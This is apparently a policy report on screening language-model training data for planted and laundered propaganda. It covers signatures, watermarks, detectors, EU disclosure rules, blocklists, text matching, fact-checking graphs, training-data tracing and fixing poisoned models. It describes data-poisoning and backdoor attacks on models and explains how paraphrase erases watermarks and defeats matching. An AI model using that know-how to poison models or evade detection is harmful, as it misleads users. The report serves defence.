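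Signatures would work better against forgery than against laundering. They could expose a fake think tank that alters a real institute's paper, because the fake one can't sign as the institute. But if a newspaper's website reprints a paid release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN and signs it automatically, the signature is valid and names the newspaper. C2PA records can refer to earlier ones, so CGTN's own signature could remain attached, but only if the newspaper's software includes it. A valid signature shows who published a text, not whether it is true, so the server that posted the bixonimania preprints could have validly signed both. C2PA deliberately does not judge records as "good" or "bad".

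### Getting text directly from publishers

A developer that receives text straight from its publisher doesn't need a signature to know who supplied it. OpenAI signed licences with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024, and Wikimedia Enterprise sells AI companies a feed of Wikipedia's articles. A direct feed avoids text from expired domains and usually from comment sections. The publisher can also send corrections. If Wired supplied its articles this way, it could tell developers to delete the one by the nonexistent Margaux Blanchard. An old Common Crawl release will still contain whatever the crawler found.

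The developer still has to keep the source label attached through filtering and rewriting, and outsiders can't check whether the developer has done so. A feed also includes the publisher's mistakes. For example, a 2010 feed from The Daily Telegraph would have included "Brazilian aardvark", a made-up name for the coati. Reddit's feed doesn't show who paid for a comment.

### Watermarks in machine-written text

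A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Normally, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for the Gemini chatbot and released as open source in 2024, changes how the software picks the token.

The watermarking software uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to give each possible next token a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the higher score wins, with ties settled at random, and the winners are paired again in further rounds with new scores. The text still reads normally because the model could have chosen any of the candidates without the watermark.

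To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In a simplified version with one round and two candidates, marked text has an expected average of

E = 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, and Σ pᵢ² is the chance that both candidates are the same token. If they differ, at least one of them has a score of 1 three times out of four. If they are the same, there is no choice to make and the expected score stays at one half.

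If the candidates match half the time, E = 0.625. Over 400 tokens, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400, or 0.025. The average for marked text would therefore be five standard deviations above 0.5, which is very unlikely by chance. But when the next word is almost certain, as in the name of a capital city, the candidates nearly always match and leave hardly any pattern.

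Paraphrasing removes the pattern because each score depends on the neighbouring tokens. If it depends on the previous four, replacing one token changes its own score and the next four. A paraphrase that changes 80% of the scores in the example would lower the average to 0.525, one standard deviation above unmarked text. The real system runs many rounds per token, so its signal is stronger, but Google warns that thorough rewriting or translation greatly reduces its detector's confidence. Developers who have a model rewrite web pages before training would therefore erase most watermarks. If the rewriting model adds its own watermark, pages written by people would carry it too.

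Many machine-written texts never have a watermark. The software that picks the tokens adds it, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) describes unmarked text as the usual case for detectors. Each company also has its own key, so a developer would need access to its competitors' detectors to find their watermarks.

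The EU's AI Act may make marks more common, because it requires companies to mark their systems' output, including text, in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI has said it will extend its marking to text as standards mature. Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft, at least, to argue that the rule shouldn't cover plain text. A propagandist using an open model could still ignore the rule.

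### Guessing from style

Without a watermark, a detector has to judge from the writing itself. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports unusually useful error rates because it measured false alarms on real web pages from before AI text was common. The researchers set Open Pangram, a free detector, to flag 1% of human-written text in a benchmark. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It caught 72% of machine-written texts in an English benchmark and 36% in other languages.

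Pangram's commercial detector did far better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages and, judging from the study's figures, caught about 87% of the machine-written English texts. Many of those texts came from 2023 models, so its results on newer models may differ. Pangram also charges by the word, so running it on billions of pages would be very expensive.

How far a developer can trust a flag also depends on how common machine-written pages are. If π is their share of all pages, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged pages that people wrote is

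(1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πs]

The table applies this to 10,000 pages, a quarter of them machine-written, which is close to the study's estimate for the web in August 2026. The study didn't measure how many machine-written pages Open Pangram catches among mixed-language pages, so the table uses the same 72% as an assumption.

| Detector and wrongly flagged share | Machine-written pages flagged | Human-written pages flagged | Share of flagged pages that people wrote |
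|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, 1% (benchmark) | 1,800 | 75 | 4% |
| Open Pangram, 4.5% (English only) | 1,800 | 338 | 16% |
| Open Pangram, 28.5% (mixed languages) | 1,800 | 2,138 | 54% |
| Commercial Pangram, 0.01% | 2,175 | 1 | under 0.1% |

Open Pangram would do worse on the best-connected domains, which filters and crawlers tend to favour. On these domains, it wrongly flagged 12.9% of old pages that were at least partly in English, and only 11.6% of pages now contain AI text. At those rates, about 58% of the flagged pages would be human-written. The mistakes also cluster on particular sites, probably because the detector reacts to their page templates, so a developer who deleted every flagged page could lose much of a reliable site.

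Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss the many planted claims that people wrote, such as the Chinese state scripts, which date from 2012 to 2022. It would also reject accurate machine translations.

### What developers must disclose in Europe

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary.

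| Source of training data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Sites it crawled itself | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer) |
| Large public datasets, such as Common Crawl | Name and link |
| Text licensed from rightsholders | Only that it has such licences and that they cover text |
| Data written by other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |
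| Pages found by live search | Nothing, unless the model learns from them |

In *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) notes that it was unclear whether to calculate the 10% separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or for all types together.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office won't check whether particular texts were in the training data.

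Few developers published summaries of their training data before enforcement began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 by early December. The researchers could find none for another 46 models that they think need one.

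The site grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people outside the company. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The AI Accountability Lab's August post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't specify which release.

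These gaps support the argument in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) that such policies often fall short of their aims. But the AI Office has begun to act. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### Could an outsider find a laundered source?

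If developers did publish lists of their top 10% of domains, the lists would be more useful than they sound, because most domains are tiny. Among the least connected 99%, the typical domain has between 9 and 28 pages in a crawl, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. A fake local newspaper with several hundred articles could therefore make the top tenth, and the Pravda network's main site very probably would if the developer had crawled it. Researchers could compare the list with known propaganda sites in an afternoon.

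But the list covers only the developer's own crawling. A Pravda article that arrived through Common Crawl would be listed only as "Common Crawl". If the developer named the release, an outsider could check whether it contained the article, as DFRLab did, but not whether the filters kept it.

Laundered text would be harder to find, even in a complete list. Only about 12% of the web pages that shared wording with Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. A summary would list the machinery manufacturer that repeated the state's wording as an ordinary company website. It would list a newspaper's domain once, with the same entry whether the developer had collected its reporting, a paid press release or a reader's comment.

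Answering the question properly requires access to the training text itself. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, two of the three developers graded highest for usefulness and transparency combined, train largely on data that anyone can download. Waight and colleagues could trace Chinese state wording to company websites only because the CulturaX dataset is also public.

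## Screening before training and tracing afterwards

Developers can examine training text that outsiders rarely see, so they can look for planted claims without waiting for publishers to sign their work. They can check a page's web address, wording, layout or claims, but a laundered claim usually has a new address and often new wording.

### Lists of excluded sites

The easiest check to run compares each page's web address with a list and drops pages from listed sites. In October 2026 GDI proposed a continually updated list, limited to sites attributed to hostile states, as a partial solution for chatbots that search the web. A developer could apply the same list to training data with little effort, since pipelines already use blocklists against spam and adult sites.

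In GDI's own test, the list kept known sites out of Claude's search results but made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with their claims. In December 2025, NewsGuard reported a much better result for a system that used two of its products. Its ratings of 35,000 publishers kept unreliable ones out of the answers, and its collection of known false claims gave the system a correction whenever a question or answer matched a claim. On 30 questions about Russian falsehoods, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 20% of the time and NewsGuard's system never did. But that system was probably given the right answer to most of the questions, so the result is only weak evidence that the publisher ratings helped.

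Both tests were about live search, so the Chinese dataset that Waight and colleagues searched gives a better idea of what a list could do for training data. Known government and news domains held 12% of the documents that shared wording with state media, and 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The table shows the effect of excluding those domains, assuming that documents without a usable address are like the rest.

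| | All Chinese documents | Documents that match state media | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 189.5 million | 3.1 million | 1.64% |
| Removed | about 14.5 million | about 370,000 | 2.6% |
| Left | about 175 million | about 2.7 million | 1.56% |

The developer would delete about 39 documents for each match removed, and the share of matching text would hardly change. Much of the deleted text would be useful. Government domains, including a court website, supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* A model trained without these domains would have to learn Chinese law from secondhand summaries.

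Someone also has to choose which sites to exclude. AI companies could rely on official sanctions lists, but those lists are short, and using them would let governments decide what models learn. Companies also don't reliably follow sanctions in live search. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yet most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

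Private companies keep longer lists, which have become the subject of a political fight in the United States. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) works as a ratings agency for online advertising, according to UnHerd (2025). In December 2025, the US government barred its head, Clare Melford, from the country. The official reason was that she and four others had advanced foreign governments' censorship campaigns against Americans, according to PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*. A federal judge has since suspended the policy behind the ban while a lawsuit continues, GDI's *A milestone for GDI’s free speech* (2026) reports.

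The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, acted against the use of such ratings in advertising. It allowed the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic to merge only if the merged company used no outside news ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which strongly opposes the condition, says that the FTC added it after a complaint from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC dropped its investigation of NewsGuard in April 2026, after three other advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings.

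None of these disputes concerned training data, but an American AI company that filtered text with the same ratings could expect similar complaints. Mistakes would also be harder to notice, because publishers can see when their advertising income falls but not when a developer drops them from training data.

### Matching known campaign text

A developer can collect articles from a known campaign and drop every page that shares enough wording with them. This would catch a state script on a machinery manufacturer's website, which an exclusion list of web addresses would miss.

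Screening for shared wording would also catch pages that quote the script for good reasons. Waight and colleagues mention that news outlets outside China sometimes quote scripted articles directly, and a measure of shared wording can't distinguish a critical report from a reprint. A developer could give matching pages less weight rather than delete them, but the critical reports would then get less weight too.

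Rewording defeats the method fairly quickly. Suppose someone copies an article and replaces a share q of its words, spread evenly through the text. A sequence of five words survives only if all five are unchanged, which has a probability of

(1 − q)⁵

Replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the sequences intact, and replacing 30% leaves 17%. For two documents of equal length, that percentage is roughly the similarity score Waight and colleagues used. The copy would therefore fall below their threshold of 0.2 once about 28% of the words had changed. If the copy is on a page four times as long as the original, the score halves, and changing 17% of the words is enough. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more sequences intact, but a thorough paraphrase changes far more than a quarter of the words.

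Matching word sequences works even less well on translations, because an English version of a Russian article shares almost none with the original. The developer could translate the campaign's articles and search for the translations, but another translator would have chosen different words. This is a serious weakness against the Pravda network, which relies on machine translation.

Developers who have a model rewrite web pages before training will reword planted text themselves, so they should match first and rewrite afterwards.

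### Handling comments separately

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to screen comments without knowing what claim to look for. All three are untested.

The most direct approach is for extraction software to remove comments, or to filter them more strictly than the article itself. This looks practical, because 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted used WordPress, so software that recognised its usual layouts would cover most of them. Forums would lose the most, because removing what users write there leaves an empty page.

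A developer could also flag pages where people can post without an account, or give them less weight. These pages make up a little under 0.8% of all crawled pages, so little text would be affected. But accurate articles would lose weight just because anyone can post beneath them, and a determined spammer can open an account.

The remaining suggestion is to compare captures of a page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Honest comments appear between crawls too, so the comparison would flag many harmless pages. It also needs an earlier capture, which doesn't exist for pages new to the crawl.

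None of these measures would stop a claim that has moved from a comment into an article. They wouldn't stop paid press releases either, because news sites publish those as main text. Changing website software may work better. WordPress accounted for nearly four fifths of the pages that accepted posts without an account, and a test copy with default settings accepted the researchers' comments. Requiring accounts by default, or limiting how fast people can post, would reduce the spam before crawlers collect it.

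### Checking the claim

Some false claims contradict recorded facts. Alber and colleagues, who planted vaccine misinformation in The Pile, built a screen that checks medical answers for such contradictions. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions from the poisoned model rose by 4.8% while its scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the attack.

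The screen uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as two terms joined by a relation, such as a drug that treats a disease. It breaks an answer into statements of that kind and flags those the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall, R) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

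F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The review reports a precision of 81.3%, but the other two figures imply about 80.3%. Either way, nearly one in five flagged items was a false alarm.

These results are for models' answers, not training text, where harmful statements are much rarer. Assuming, for illustration, that half the test content was harmful, the screen wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the harmless half. At those rates, if a developer ran it on 100,000 medical passages, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 92 and wrongly flag more than 20,000 others. A developer might accept that loss when training a small medical model, but probably not when screening the whole web.

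Laundered claims can also enter the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues explain that researchers build these graphs from medical papers, and examine whether machine-written text could corrupt them. In April 2024 a graph would probably not have contained bixonimania, so the screen could have flagged it, along with any real disease that was equally new. Once the Cureus paper had described bixonimania as real, a program that read journals automatically could have added it to the graph.

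Fields outside medicine often lack a comparable database. For example, nobody keeps a complete and current record of which army holds each Ukrainian village, and claims about villages are the kind that fill a data void.

### Five articles and one press release

A developer without a database of facts might accept a claim only if several websites agree on it. This works when each website got its information independently. In the invented example below, a company announces that its wristband halves the number of migraines, and five articles follow.

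| Article | Where it got the claim | Does it mention the press release? |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper's website | Reprints the release automatically | Yes |
| Trade magazine | Shortens the release | No |
| Health blog | Paraphrases the magazine | No |
| Spanish news site | Translates the newspaper's copy | No |
| Machine-written site | Combines the blog and the magazine | No |

Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports it, and that a reporter who looks into it is four times as likely to publish it if it is true. After k independent reports, the odds that it is true are

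4ᵏ to 1

Five independent reports would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. But all five articles depend on one announcement, so k is at most 1 and the probability is at most 80%. Even 80% is too high, because nobody looked into the claim and the company would have announced it whether or not it was true. A program that counts websites would still use k = 5 and arrive at 99.9%.

Text matching could link the newspaper's copy to the magazine's, but probably not to the blog or the Spanish translation. Shared mistakes are sometimes a better clue. The four British newspapers that wrote about the "Brazilian aardvark" used different sentences, but they are unlikely to have all invented the same name independently.

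A model can sometimes detect that articles share an origin if they cite it, but laundering removes that kind of attribution. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry.

A rule that counts pages would especially favor campaigns that publish in bulk. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said that the Pravda network published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That figure appears to come from dividing 3.6 million articles a year by 207 claims, which gives about 17,400. If so, it is too high, because it counts the network's ordinary reposts as articles promoting those claims. But a few hundred copies would be enough to mislead a program that counted pages.

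### Tracing an answer to its training text

If a claim gets past these checks, the developer may first learn of it from a model's answer, and can then search the training data for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for three of the Allen Institute's Olmo models. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

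Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long. The tool therefore uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Finding a phrase in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps, because each step halves what is left. The tool then works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
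2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 450 tokens would keep at most 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they fit the question and the whole answer.

Tracing takes about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, an Olmo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open a matching document and see which website it came from.

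The tool is less useful for laundered claims. It finds documents that contain the final wording, which may be a newspaper's or Wikipedia's rather than the original publisher's. If a phrase appears in 18,000 copies, the user sees ten chosen at random, which are unlikely to include the earliest. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer.

Rewording makes tracing harder, as it does filtering. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents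 share. Paraphrasing prose breaks up matches in the same way.

Influence estimates try to answer the harder question of what caused an answer. For a document z in training data D, the influence on an answer y can be defined as

I(z, y) = log P(y | D) − log P(y | D without z)

where P is the probability that a model trained on that data gives the answer. Measuring this exactly would mean training a new model for each document, so researchers estimate it from how each document changes the weights. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test of such estimates, in which researchers train a model further on a set of short texts and pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards. The method then has to find the texts that state those facts. Liu and colleagues consider one classical method, influence functions, far too expensive for trillions of tokens.

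Laundering would be a problem even if estimates of each article's influence were exact. If five articles repeat the wristband claim, removing one may hardly change the model's answer, because the other four remain. Each article would then seem to have little influence, although the model would never have learned the claim without the five. To find the cause, the developer would have to remove all five at once, and would first need to know that they were related.

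DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl and removing harmful material before the next model trains on it. Anyone can do this, and it is especially useful to small developers who rely on public data. But an audit that looks up known propaganda sites, like an exclusion list, would catch RT's article on RT's site but miss a local newspaper's paraphrase of it.

### Correcting a trained model

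DFRLab claims that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model. This is close to right if fixing the model means making it exactly as it would have been without the planted text. Unlearning methods try to do this with less computation, but Waight and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that these methods can't easily remove particular influences without making the model worse.

But a developer usually only needs to stop the model from repeating the claim, and later training sometimes does this. It suppressed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor and most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, however, so a developer can't assume that routine post-training will be enough.

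It may also be possible to edit a single fact in a trained model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert a chosen medical error without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. The test used 1,025 false statements. The same method should be able to replace a planted error with the truth, though the experiment only inserted errors. It would be much less useful against a general slant, such as warmer answers about a government, because there is no single fact to change.

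Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and supply a correction when a user asks about a false claim, as NewsGuard's system did. This is quick and cheap, but it works only for claims that someone has already debunked, and only where the developer controls the chatbot, so people who download an open model and run it themselves won't get the corrections.

When retraining is necessary, it doesn't always have to start from the beginning, because developers normally save copies of a model during training. If the planted text was only in the last 100 billion tokens of a 6-trillion-token run, the developer could return to the copy saved before those tokens and repeat less than 2% of the training. This wouldn't work if the planted text were scattered through the whole run, as most web pages are.

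Full retraining also helps only if the developer has found the planted text. If the developer deletes the press release but misses the blog and the Spanish translation, the claim stays in the data and the new model could learn it too.
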